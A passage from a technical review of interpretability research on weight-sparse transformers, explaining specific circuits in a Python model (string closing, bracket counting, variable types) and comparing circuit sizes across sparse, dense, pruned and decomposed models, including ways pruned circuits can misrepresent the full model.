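### Closing a string

Each prompt opens a string with `("` or `('`, and the model has to close it with `")` or `')`. The circuit uses two neurons in the model's first MLP (layer 0) and one attention head in layer 10.

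1. The embeddings of the two opening tokens use different residual channels: 207 for `("` and 205 for `('`.
2. Neuron 863 reads channel 207 and is active on `("`. Neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and is active on `('`.
3. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. They push channel 985 in the same direction, so it marks an opening quote of either type. They push channel 460 in opposite directions, so its sign gives the type.
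4. In layer 10, head 82 computes its key from channel 985 and its value from channel 460. Its query is about the same at every token.
5. At the last token, the head attends to the opening quote because of that token's key. It copies the value from there into channel 83, and the sign of channel 83 determines the closing quote.

The circuit's 12 nodes are two channel reads and two neurons in the MLP, a write and a read for each of channels 985 and 460, the head's query, key and value, and the write to channel 83. Of its 9 edges, two lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, two lead into the head and one leads out of it. The embeddings and the output matrix have no masks, so their weights don't count.

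The table follows the signs through the circuit, using the attention weights in Gao and colleagues' diagram.

| | Opening quote is `("` | Opening quote is `('` |
|---|---|---|
| Active neuron in layer 0 | 863 | 2790 |
| Channel 985 | negative | negative |
| Key (−2.5 × channel 985) | positive | positive |
| Score (positive query × key) | high | high |
| Channel 460 | positive | negative |
| Value (1.56 × channel 460) | positive | negative |
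| Channel 83 at the last token (4.0 × value) | positive | negative |
| Answer | `")` | `')` |

The paper's text describes channel 985 as positive on both quotes, but with the weights in the diagram it has to be negative. A positive value would give the opening quote a negative key, and the head would attend to other tokens. A negative value times the negative key weight gives a positive key, so the mechanism is the same despite the discrepancy in sign.

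The query can be constant because the head always attends to the same thing, but it has to be large. The diagram gives it a bias of +6. Suppose the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at 29 other tokens. If the head has the usual 16 query channels, the score at the quote is 6 × 5 / √16 = 7.5, and the quote gets 98% of the attention. With a query of zero, every token would get 3%, and the quote's type would reach the last token at a thirtieth of its strength.

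Gao and colleagues tested whether the query depends on the text by fixing it at a constant across the whole pretraining distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, against 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Both increases are small because few tokens in a Python file are closing quotes. The constant preserves about 82% of the query's contribution, so treating the query as constant is a good approximation, but not exact. The remaining variation may be why the query is among the 12 nodes, since mean ablation would leave a truly constant node unchanged and pruning could remove it without raising the loss.

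Gao and colleagues say they are confident that the model closes strings this way on the task's prompts, and "reasonably confident" about the next circuit.

### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. In Gao and colleagues' explanation, the model detects opening brackets, averages over the context, and then compares the average with a threshold.

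The embedding of `[` writes to channels 759, 826 and 1711. In layer 2, head 125 adds these channels together in one value channel, which is therefore active at every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so all its scores are about equal and it spreads its attention evenly. Its output is an average over the context, which it writes to channel 1249:

channel 1249 ≈ *c* × (number of opening brackets so far) / (number of tokens so far),

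where *c* is a constant.

Gao and colleagues call this quantity the list depth, but the formula gives the density of opening brackets. The two are nearly interchangeable in short prompts of similar length. As described, the circuit also never subtracts a bracket after its list closes.

The model then has to turn a quantity that varies continuously into a choice between two answers. Head 80 in layer 4 does this with an attention sink, a trainable number that takes part in the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token with no value to copy. If *b* is the sink and *s*ᵢ the score of token *i*, the share of attention that goes to real tokens is

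Σ exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*b*) + Σ exp(*s*ᵢ)].

When the scores are far below *b*, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head outputs almost nothing, but the sink hardly matters once the scores are far above *b*. Head 80 takes its query from channel 1249, so doubling the bracket average doubles the scores. Suppose *b* is 10 and one token dominates the rest, with a score of 7 in a flat list and 14 in a nested list. The share of attention on real tokens then rises from 5% in the flat list to 98% in the nested one. In the nested list, the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which makes the model predict `]]`.

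If this explanation is right, the model should make particular mistakes. The averages below are for invented prompts, with *c* = 1 and a threshold of 0.07.

| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]]` (wrong) |
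| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake on the unpruned model. When they put a comment containing an unmatched opening bracket above a flat list of five numbers, the model closed the list with `]]`. They also gave the model nested lists of up to about 70 elements to test what they call context dilution. As the lists grew, the probability of `]]` fell along with the activation of channel 1249, until the model got the answer wrong.

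These tests are stronger evidence than a low task loss because they use the full model on kinds of input that played no part in pruning. If the circuit worked only because of ablation, there would be no particular reason for it to predict the full model's mistakes correctly. The tests mainly support the averaging step, though, because a different thresholding mechanism could produce the same errors. The formula also implies that a completed list earlier in the file should cause errors, unless something outside the described circuit compensates for closing brackets. Gao and colleagues report only the case of an unmatched bracket.

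Dense models of similar capability also fail on long nested lists, so reading a sparse circuit led the researchers to a flaw that dense models share. This doesn't establish that dense models average brackets in the same way, because a model that lost information about early tokens for some other reason would also do worse as lists got longer.

### Tracking a variable's type

Gao and colleagues understand the circuit for the variable `current` less completely. The model can't choose between `.add` and `+=` just by finding earlier uses of the name, because the `set()` or `""` token after the equals sign gives the type, and its embedding doesn't contain the name.

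The circuit solves this in two hops. In layer 4, head 73 attends to recent tokens and copies the embedding of `current` into the `set()` or `""` token, which then carries both the name and the type. When `current` appears again, head 26 in layer 6 uses the name as its query, attends to the token with a matching key, and copies the type from there to the end of the prompt.

The description covers four query-key channels and three value channels. The researchers believe the model works this way "from inspecting the circuit", but they don't report testing the explanation on new inputs, as they do for brackets. OpenAI's announcement describes explanations of this kind as partial but predictive of the model's behaviour. For example, this one predicts that editing layer 4 to copy another variable's name into the `set()` token would make head 26 find the wrong line.

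### Cleaning up by hand

The drawings of these circuits are simpler than the circuits the pruning algorithm returned. Researchers spent part of each day of work removing nodes that had little effect on the loss. The diagram of the bracket circuit shows 7 nodes and 4 edges but leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7.

Leaving these out required rescaling the layer 2 write to channel 1249 and the layer 4 write to channel 1079, as described in the section on training. One attention head in layer 3 does essentially the same computation as layer 2, and another copies the result. The researchers say they removed layer 3 mostly for simplicity.

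The researchers warn that rescaling could hide superposition. Suppose two writes to a channel are always proportional on the task's prompts, but one of them also marks comments elsewhere in the file. Merging the two would leave the task loss unchanged and make the channel appear to have a single meaning. The table compares their checks on the pretraining loss for both simplifications with the one for the query.

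| Simplification | Rise in loss if zeroed (nats per token) | Rise in loss with the simpler replacement | Share of the effect not captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| String circuit's query becomes a constant | 0.000147 | 0.000026 | 18% |
| Last MLP becomes linear | 0.000269 | 0.000058 | 22% |
| Layer 3 write becomes a multiple of the layer 2 write, plus a constant | 0.004 | 0.0007 | 18% |

In each case, the simpler replacement fails to reproduce about a fifth of the effect. This might be noise or a second function that matters on other inputs. The comparison also favors the simplifications, because zeroing an activation that is normally far from zero can itself harm the model's performance. Gao and colleagues reasonably treat the two bracket cases as harmless redundancy, but a full account of the model would have to explain the remaining fifth.

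### Nodes outside their task

Researchers hope that weight-sparse models will eventually let them read circuits without starting from a task. They would label every node, then trace circuits by following the edges. This is practical only if the nodes have few edges, so Gao and colleagues counted every edge attached to the main parts of each circuit.

| Circuit | Parts counted | All edges attached to them | Gao and colleagues' view of tracing it without task data |
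|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | Optimistic |
| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | "may be difficult" |
| Brackets | 6 channels | 283 | "likely be difficult" |
| Brackets, with the parts left out of the drawing | 6 channels, 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,500 | |

The parts of the string circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 connect those parts to the rest of the model and have nothing to do with the task. For brackets, someone without the task prompts would have to pick out a few relevant edges from hundreds.

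A node's meaning on the task may not hold elsewhere. Gao and colleagues looked at the string circuit's write to channel 83 across the whole pretraining distribution. The value written is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings, which is what the circuit needs. But they say they cherry-picked this node and that some others are less clean. They describe randomly selected nodes, excluding dead ones, as "somewhat interpretable".

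A label such as "inside a list" may also be incomplete because it leaves out how strongly the node is active. One node in the bracket circuit has one value for tokens outside a list, another for tokens in a flat list and a third for tokens in a nested list. Some key channels grow steadily through the prompt, which makes a head favour recent tokens. Gao and colleagues tested how much these magnitudes matter by replacing each node in a circuit with one that could take only two values, then measuring the task loss. They could often do this without much damage, though the results were noisy. Nodes were generally easier to reduce to two values in models with more nonzero weights at the same total size, but these models have larger circuits, so the smallest circuits don't necessarily have the nodes that are easiest to describe.

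In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool for browsing the MLP neurons and residual channels of the Python model. The tool labels high positive and high negative activations separately, because both carry meaning in this model. One neuron, for example, is strongly positive on the keyword `for` and strongly negative on the function `sorted`. The developers wrote a labelling program for Python because a general-purpose one gave useless descriptions such as "snippets of code". They warn that the work is not fully validated and that researchers should use it with caution.

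### Describing single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim went further and tried to describe individual weights across all kinds of text. They took random nonzero weights from MLP layers and asked which tokens each one matters for.

The program sets one weight at a time to zero and measures how much the model's prediction changes at every token. It gives the most affected passages to a language model, which writes a short Python function that should return true wherever the weight matters. The program tries 100 such functions for each weight and keeps the best.

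To score a function *f*, the program removes the weight everywhere except where *f* is true:

recovery = 1 − (*L*_f − *L*₀) / (*L*_∅ − *L*₀).

Here *L*₀ is the loss of the intact model, *L*_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and *L*_f is the loss with the weight restored only where *f* is true. The inverse is the recovery when the weight is restored only where *f* is false. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its function is true on no more than half of the tokens. A function true on a random 40% of tokens would recover about 40% of the loss and score about 0.4.

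In one successful case, removing a single weight in layer 6 of the Python model raises the loss by 0.00042 nats per token. Restoring the weight only on the words `import` and `from` reverses the whole increase, while restoring it only on the other words does not reduce the loss.

The study compared the Python model with Drori's sparse and dense models of children's stories and with Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The strictest measure counts a weight only if its average score on ten more text samples reliably passes.

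| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the column for new text. Repeated sampling lowers all these figures but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Stable differences between weights account for 85% to 90% of the variation in scores for the sparse models but 47% for Pythia, so much of Pythia's apparent success depends on which text the researchers happened to sample.

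The difference between sparse and dense models is convincing because it held for all four language models that wrote the functions. The absolute rates varied by up to 30 percentage points across those four models, so they are much less certain.

Even in the Python model, 85% of the sampled weights failed the strictest test. Some probably failed because they have little effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats passed. Other weights may have failed because their role, though clear, can't be expressed as a short function of nearby tokens. The choice of text may also have lowered the pass rate. OpenAI has not released the original training data, so the study used CodeParrot, a public Python dataset, on which the model's loss was 2.34 nats per token. The models in Gao and colleagues' comparison of sizes had pretraining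 losses of around 1. Lin and colleagues found a similar mismatch and had to simplify a public Python dataset before the model's activations made sense.

Measuring a weight's effect, as this study does, is safer than judging the weight by its size. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, describes interference weights, large weights between components that never interact on real data. These weights look like part of a mechanism but play no useful role. In a toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the intended circuit.

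Single weights can also reveal detail hidden by a label based on a node's activation alone, because the activation combines the weights' effects. One neuron in the Python model appears to detect numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights have functions that distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for verbs of speech. Some of its weights respond to "said" and "whispered", while others suppress it on "thought" and "believed".

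Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also re-examined the two neurons that recognise quotes in the string circuit. Neuron 2790 has three nonzero inputs. The circuit uses the input from channel 205, which scored 0.98, so that input has a clear description on ordinary code as well as on the task. Another input seems to respond to single-quoted items in lists, but scored only 0.34. The neuron therefore also has a role outside the task, which researchers only partly understand.

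Another weight they link to the string circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. A function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. A function that also used the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. The drawing of 12 nodes doesn't explain this role, because every prompt used to find them ended where the string should close.

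## Comparing circuit sizes between models

Gao and colleagues compared circuit sizes in a sparse and a dense model on all 20 tasks to test whether weight-sparse models have simpler circuits in general. Three circuits chosen because they looked simple can't show this. The result depends on what they held equal between the two models and on what they counted.

### Holding performance equal

A model that predicts badly may have small circuits only because it computes very little. Gao and colleagues therefore chose a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. A sparse model needs far more compute than a dense one to reach a given loss, so the two models were not matched on training compute.

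The circuits also have to perform equally well, since allowing more mistakes makes a smaller circuit possible. For each task and model, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, then repeated the search with other targets. They plot the results for task losses from 0.5 nats down to 0.002, with circuits from about 256 edges to about 65,000. Lower losses took more edges, but at any given loss the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

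Each point on these curves is a geometric mean over the tasks. If *E*ᵢ is the number of edges in the circuit for task *i*, the reported size is

exp( (1/20) Σᵢ ln *E*ᵢ ).

The table uses invented sizes for three tasks to show how this differs from an ordinary average.

| | Dense model | Sparse model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Task 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Task 3 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
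| Ordinary average | 3,700 | 1,703 | 2.2 |
| Geometric mean | 1,000 | 171 | 5.8 |

The ordinary average depends mostly on the largest circuit, while the geometric mean weights each task's ratio equally. The figure of 16 is therefore a typical ratio, and the advantage could be much smaller on some tasks, including the hardest ones.

### How size and sparsity change the trade-off

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models of different sizes and compared their pretraining loss with the size of their circuits. An ideal change to the model would lower both.

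| Change to the model or its training | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number of weights | Higher | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training data | Lower | Generally larger |

Only the second change, making the models wider without adding layers, improves both measures. It leaves each neuron and channel with fewer connections. A wider model also has more places to put its nonzero weights. Doubling the total number of weights adds about one bit of choice in where each nonzero weight goes, so the larger model can represent everything the smaller one can and more.

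Mildly limiting how many activations can be nonzero improves the trade-off, but a strict limit harms predictions so much that other settings do better on both measures.

In the third row, longer training made the models better at predicting code but harder to interpret, so pretraining loss alone is not enough to judge them. Gao and colleagues found this only for the amounts of data they tried. They also caution that numbers are hard to compare across plots because their experiments used slightly different settings at different times.

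### Counting edges or nodes

Counting edges favours sparse models regardless of how they organise a computation. In a dense model, 100 channels and 100 neurons that read from them add 10,000 edges to a circuit. In a model where 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, the same number of nodes picked at random would add about 100 edges. The sparse circuit looks 100 times simpler, although a reader has just as many nodes to interpret.

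A node is useful only if it connects to others in the circuit, so the nodes in real circuits aren't random. The string circuit described earlier has 12 nodes and 9 edges. With every possible connection between those nodes, as in a dense model, it would have 15 edges. The advantage is small here, but it can grow with the circuit, since the number of possible connections rises roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

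A 16-fold difference in edges therefore doesn't determine the difference in nodes. If both circuits had the same fraction of their possible edges, the sparse circuit would have about a quarter as many nodes. If the sparse circuit had only a sixteenth of its possible edges and the dense circuit had all of its own, they would have the same number of nodes.

Edge counts are still useful because someone reading a circuit has to follow its connections, and 9 are easier to follow than 15. But they can't show whether sparse training concentrated a behaviour in fewer units or only removed connections between them.

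Drori's replication on English stories gives some evidence on this because it counts nodes. The sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's at the same task loss, both for matching a pronoun to a name and for the task with two names. Only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for choosing between a full stop and a question mark, and the reduction was smaller than on the other tasks.

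Weight-sparse training can reduce the number of nodes as well as edges, though not reliably. These results come from zero ablation, and Drori considers it an open question whether sparse models would keep their advantage under a pruning method that gives more faithful circuits.

### Removing weights after training

If having few weights were enough to simplify a model's circuits, we could train a dense model and delete most of its weights, which would take much less compute than training a sparse model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that assigns images to 1,000 classes. DeiT-III divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

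Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, mostly with Wanda, which deletes weights that are small or usually receive small inputs. Brief further training then recovered some of the lost accuracy. With training on the image labels, accuracy was 80.4% with 70% of the weights removed and 61.5% with 90% removed, compared with 83.7% for the original model.

Zhang then learned a mask over 74,160 nodes for each of 100 classes, following Gao and colleagues. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belonged to the class, with every node outside the circuit set to its mean activation. Zhang compared circuits that agreed equally well with their own models, and limited how much pruning affected the normalisation layers, as a later section explains.

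The table gives the results for the models retrained on labels. The last column multiplies the second by the fourth.

| Model | Weights left | Nodes in the average circuit | Share of the remaining weights in the circuit | Share of the original weights in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 15.0% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| 70% removed | 30% | 15.8% | 24.2% | 7.3% |
| 90% removed | 10% | 15.8% | 24.9% | 2.5% |

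The number of weights in the circuits fell by factors of about 3 and 9, but the number in the whole models fell by factors of 3.3 and 10, so the circuits made up a slightly larger share of the remaining weights. The number of nodes in the circuits increased. In the four models pruned with Wanda, which differed in how much Zhang removed and how they were retrained, circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than in the dense model, or about 420 to 620 nodes more than the dense model's 11,100.

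The retraining explains some of this growth. When Zhang gave the dense model the same further training without removing any weights, its circuits grew by 0.24 points. Removing 70% of the weights added another 0.58 points. Deleting the smallest weights regardless of their inputs made circuits grow the most, by 2.12 points.

The growth is small, and part of it may come from mean ablation. Zhang repeated the test on 20 classes, replacing removed activations with ones from images of other classes. With this ablation, circuits in a model with 70% of its weights removed were still larger than in the dense model, but at 90% there was no clear difference. The absolute sizes are even less certain. On the same 20 classes, quadrupling the penalty for each node reduced the dense model's circuits from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%. Still, none of the settings Zhang tried produced clearly smaller circuits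 in the pruned models than in the dense one.

Zhang's explanation is that sparse training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Wanda and similar pruning methods don't move a concept from many neurons into a few. Gao and colleagues also start with dense models, but they tighten the limit on nonzero weights gradually, usually over the first half of training, and deleted connections can return. Zhang trained the pruned models for two passes through the training images and kept the deleted weights at zero.

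This is plausible but untested. The two studies also differ in kind of data, model width and degree of sparsity (at most 1 nonzero weight in 10 for Zhang, about 1 in 1,000 for Gao and colleagues). Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights, which would remove most of these differences.

Further training can simplify an existing model if it rewards sparsity directly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applied this to attention in GPT-2 and the larger OLMo-7B. In each attention head, it added a gate to every link through which one token reads from another. The gate is open with probability σ(*q* · *k*), where *q* is the query of the token that reads, *k* is the key of the token being read, and σ is the sigmoid function. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping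 the model's loss close to its original value.

GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 with only 0.22% of its links active, and OLMo's rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 with 0.44% active. Draye and colleagues then ranked heads and links by the effect of patching each one, and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Across several standard tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

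The range for links partly results from the training, which had already closed more than 99% of them. The reduction in heads is better evidence of a simpler computation, since the training did not remove any heads. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. However, Draye and colleagues left the weights and MLP neurons dense, so their method simplifies only the movement of information between tokens.

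### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Training language models with sparse weights takes a lot of compute, and Barez and colleagues list instability and difficulty of scaling as its main limitations. It also produces a new model, whereas people usually want to understand an existing one. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to have high losses on the same tokens, with a correlation about as strong as that between dense models trained from different random seeds. This gives some hope that the two kinds of model work alike, but models can have high losses on the same tokens and still predict them in different ways.

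Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model while keeping the dense one fixed. They added a bridge before every attention block and MLP, consisting of an encoder and a decoder that translate between the two models' residual streams. The encoder applies a linear map to the dense model's activations and keeps only the largest values, which makes them sparse. The decoder maps sparse activations back to dense ones with another linear map.

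The training adds three terms to the usual loss.

1. The encoder has to predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder has to do the reverse.
2. The dense model runs up to some layer, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. The result has to match the dense model's prediction, as measured by KL divergence.
3. The sparse model runs first, the decoder translates, and the dense model finishes. The result again has to match the dense model's own prediction.

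In principle, either model could run each attention block and each MLP, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations across four layers. The researchers trained only on runs with a single switch between models, which they describe as a first-order approximation.

A bridge lets a researcher test a node of the sparse model in the dense one. The researcher finds the change in the node's activation between two versions of a prompt and converts it into a change in the dense model's activations:

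change at token *t* = *s* · (*a*′ₜ − *a*ₜ) · *d*.

Here *a*ₜ is the node's activation on the original prompt, *a*′ₜ is its activation on the version of the prompt with the other answer, and *s* is a strength between 0 and 1. The vector *d* is the decoder's row for that channel, rescaled to account for the different sizes of the two residual streams.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated this twice, with two sparse models bridged to the same four-layer dense model. In the first case, they pruned on the quotation-mark task and chose a channel that carries the quote type into the last attention layer. They gave both models a double-quoted string and shifted the channel's value towards what it would be for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply.

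The second demonstration used a task where the model must write a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. Gao and colleagues chose a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. On a prompt ending in `return True`, changing this channel made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than for quotes. They interpret the change as a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

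In both cases, the researchers used the sparse model to find a direction that affects the dense model's answer as predicted. This is useful, but it is much less than finding the dense model's circuit. They picked one channel by hand in each case, and the dense model might compute the quote type in many more steps than the sparse model does. The size of a circuit in one model therefore can't be inferred from the size of the circuit in the model it is bridged to.

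Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They propose training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text involving deception or refusals, because covering everything a frontier model does would take too much compute.

### Rewriting dense weights as sparse ones

A cheaper approach is to keep the dense model and rewrite its weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix *W* as a product of two sparse matrices:

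*W* ≈ *AB*.

*A* turns an input into a short list of intermediate numbers, and *B* turns those into the output. Each intermediate number serves as a new unit. The nonzero entries in its column of *A* show which inputs the unit depends on, and those in its row of *B* show which outputs it affects. The algorithm fixes the number of nonzero entries, then minimises the error in the matrix's output on a sample of real activations. It can also work from the weights alone. This reproduces the matrix more closely, but when few entries are nonzero, it harms the model's predictions more than using activations does.

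The researchers find a circuit by ranking the units by attribution and keeping the top *k*. They replace the rest with means, as Gao and colleagues do, but they compute those means over the task's prompts and do not learn a mask.

They first replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared the result with transcoders (auxiliary networks trained to imitate an MLP with few active units) and with another method that splits weights into components. At equal language-modelling loss, their circuits needed fewer edges and units to preserve the behaviour, and the decomposition used less than 1% as much data. These circuits describe only one matrix, with the rest of the model intact, so their sizes aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues' circuits.

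Yan and colleagues also tested whether splitting the matrix was enough without sparsity. They factorised the same GPT-2 matrix exactly into two dense ones, and the resulting circuits needed more edges than the sparse ones. This comparison has the problem described above, because a dense unit has more edges than a sparse one. The matrix connects 3,072 neurons to 768 channels, so each dense unit has 3,840 edges. A sparse unit averages roughly 1,500 in their main setting, with about 767 units per matrix. A dense circuit with the same number of units would therefore have about 2.5 times as many edges.

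The most relevant experiment replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model trained sparse from the start.

| | Data used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2 | 4.2 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposed GPT-2 after fine-tuning | 20.6 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Model trained sparse | 2.9 billion tokens | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

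The errors from the separate matrices added up, but fine-tuning the nonzero entries corrected most of the combined error. The data column excludes the text originally used to train GPT-2, so the saving in data applies only to someone who already has a dense model.

On two of four tasks, the decomposed model and the model trained to be sparse had circuits of broadly similar size. On the other two, ablating the circuits found in the sparse-trained model hardly reduced its performance or even improved it, while the decomposition still gave usable circuits.

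This comparison does not establish that decomposition beats sparse training in general. The sparse model kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on its activations, so it was far less constrained than Gao and colleagues' models. Its circuits also came from attribution ranking, which did much worse than learned masks in Gao and colleagues' tests.

Zhang cites the decomposition as a case where an already trained model does yield smaller circuits, and notes that the decomposition creates new units while pruning keeps the old ones. Deleting weights leaves a concept spread over many neurons, but a new unit can collect it in one place.

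### Neurons in ordinary language models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) reports that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. This challenges the assumption behind all the methods above that the neurons of a dense model are a poor starting point for circuits.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of the MLP, after its neurons have written to the residual channels, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves. Using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. The suggested reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons during training. No such function acts on the separate coordinates of the output.

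A better attribution method closed the rest of the gap. For a given prompt, it treats the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants. The model then behaves linearly, so a single backward pass scores every neuron.

The test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The study counts a neuron separately at each token position, so the 200 include repeats. The count excludes attention and residual channels, which Gao and colleagues include.

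The result weakens the case for always translating a dense model into other units before looking for circuits. It does not undermine the 16-fold difference, because Gao and colleagues already used neuron activations as nodes in both models.

Circuit size also depends heavily on the unit of measurement. When the researchers pruned the edges between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the preference. For a single question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons, and they hand-picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

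## How a small, accurate circuit can misdescribe the model

Mask training rewards a circuit for giving right answers with few nodes, but not for reaching them the way the full model does. If a set of nodes happens to do the task when every other node is held at its mean activation, training can keep that set even if the full model never uses it that way. The circuit then accurately describes the pruned model but misdescribes the original.

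Gao and colleagues expect such accidents to be rare, but optimising the mask selects for them. The section on replacement values gave one example, a neuron that becomes active when the mask removes the neuron inhibiting it. Two nodes that cancel each other are a simpler example.

### Two nodes that cancel

Suppose a model chooses between "she" and "he" after a name. Let *g* be +1 for a female name and −1 for a male one. Node A adds 3*g* to the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", and node B adds −3*g*. These two nodes cancel for every name, so together they give the full model no preference. If female and male names are equally common, each node's mean contribution is zero.

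The table shows what happens when the mask keeps A and removes B.

| Replacement for node B | B's contribution | Lead of the right pronoun | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | −3*g* | 0 | 0.69 |
| Zero or the mean | 0 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Value from a random prompt | +3 or −3 | 0 or 6, equally often | 0.35 on average |
| Value from the paired prompt with the other gender | +3*g* | 6 | 0.002 |

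Removing B raises the probability of the right pronoun from chance to 95%. Someone reading the circuit would see a gender detector connected to the correct output and would reasonably conclude that the model uses it to choose pronouns. Zero and mean ablation both give this misleading result. Counterfactual patching makes it worse, because it sets B to its value for the opposite gender, which adds to A's contribution. The circuit misses the usual target of 0.15 nats only under resample ablation, because B still cancels A half of the time.

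Such pairs could easily arise in a real model. Information stays in the residual stream until a later layer subtracts it, so a model that uses gender in its middle layers may learn to remove it before the output.

Now suppose the full model can do the task because ten other nodes each add 0.4*g*. A and B still cancel, so the right pronoun leads by 4 and the loss is 0.018. The mask could keep five of the ten nodes, for a lead of 2 and a loss of 0.13, or only A, for a lead of 3 and a loss of 0.05. Training favours the circuit with only A because it is smaller and more accurate.

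Node A also passes the test of ablating the circuit in the full model. Without A, node B reduces the lead from 4 to 1, which raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.31. The circuit looks both sufficient and necessary, even though A and B together contribute nothing to the full model's answer.

A commenter on Drori's post reports similar results from pruning graphs built by parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts. The commenter argues that if one can ablate many nodes in a large graph, one can get almost any result from the few that remain, just by choosing important nodes whose effects normally cancel.

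In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition that rules out circuits like this one. In their version of parameter decomposition, parts count as unnecessary on an input only if ablating any combination of them has little effect on the output. In the example, a circuit containing only A implies that B and the other ten nodes are unnecessary. Ablating all eleven leaves a lead of 3, close to the full model's 4. But ablating the ten and keeping B reduces the lead to zero, so the eleven nodes don't meet the definition.

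### Four failures in models of children's stories

Jacob Drori looked for failures of this kind in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He trained four two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and the other three had between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. His pruning method closely followed that of Gao and colleagues, except that it set removed nodes to zero. The circuits were small and looked interpretable, but he found four ways they misdescribed the models.

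Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of the pronoun task. In the ordinary task, the model completes prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori changed the targets to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No good model of English would complete the sentences this way, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 nats, or about 95% probability on the target. Drori computed this loss over the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to make "is" and "when" likely as well as choose between them.

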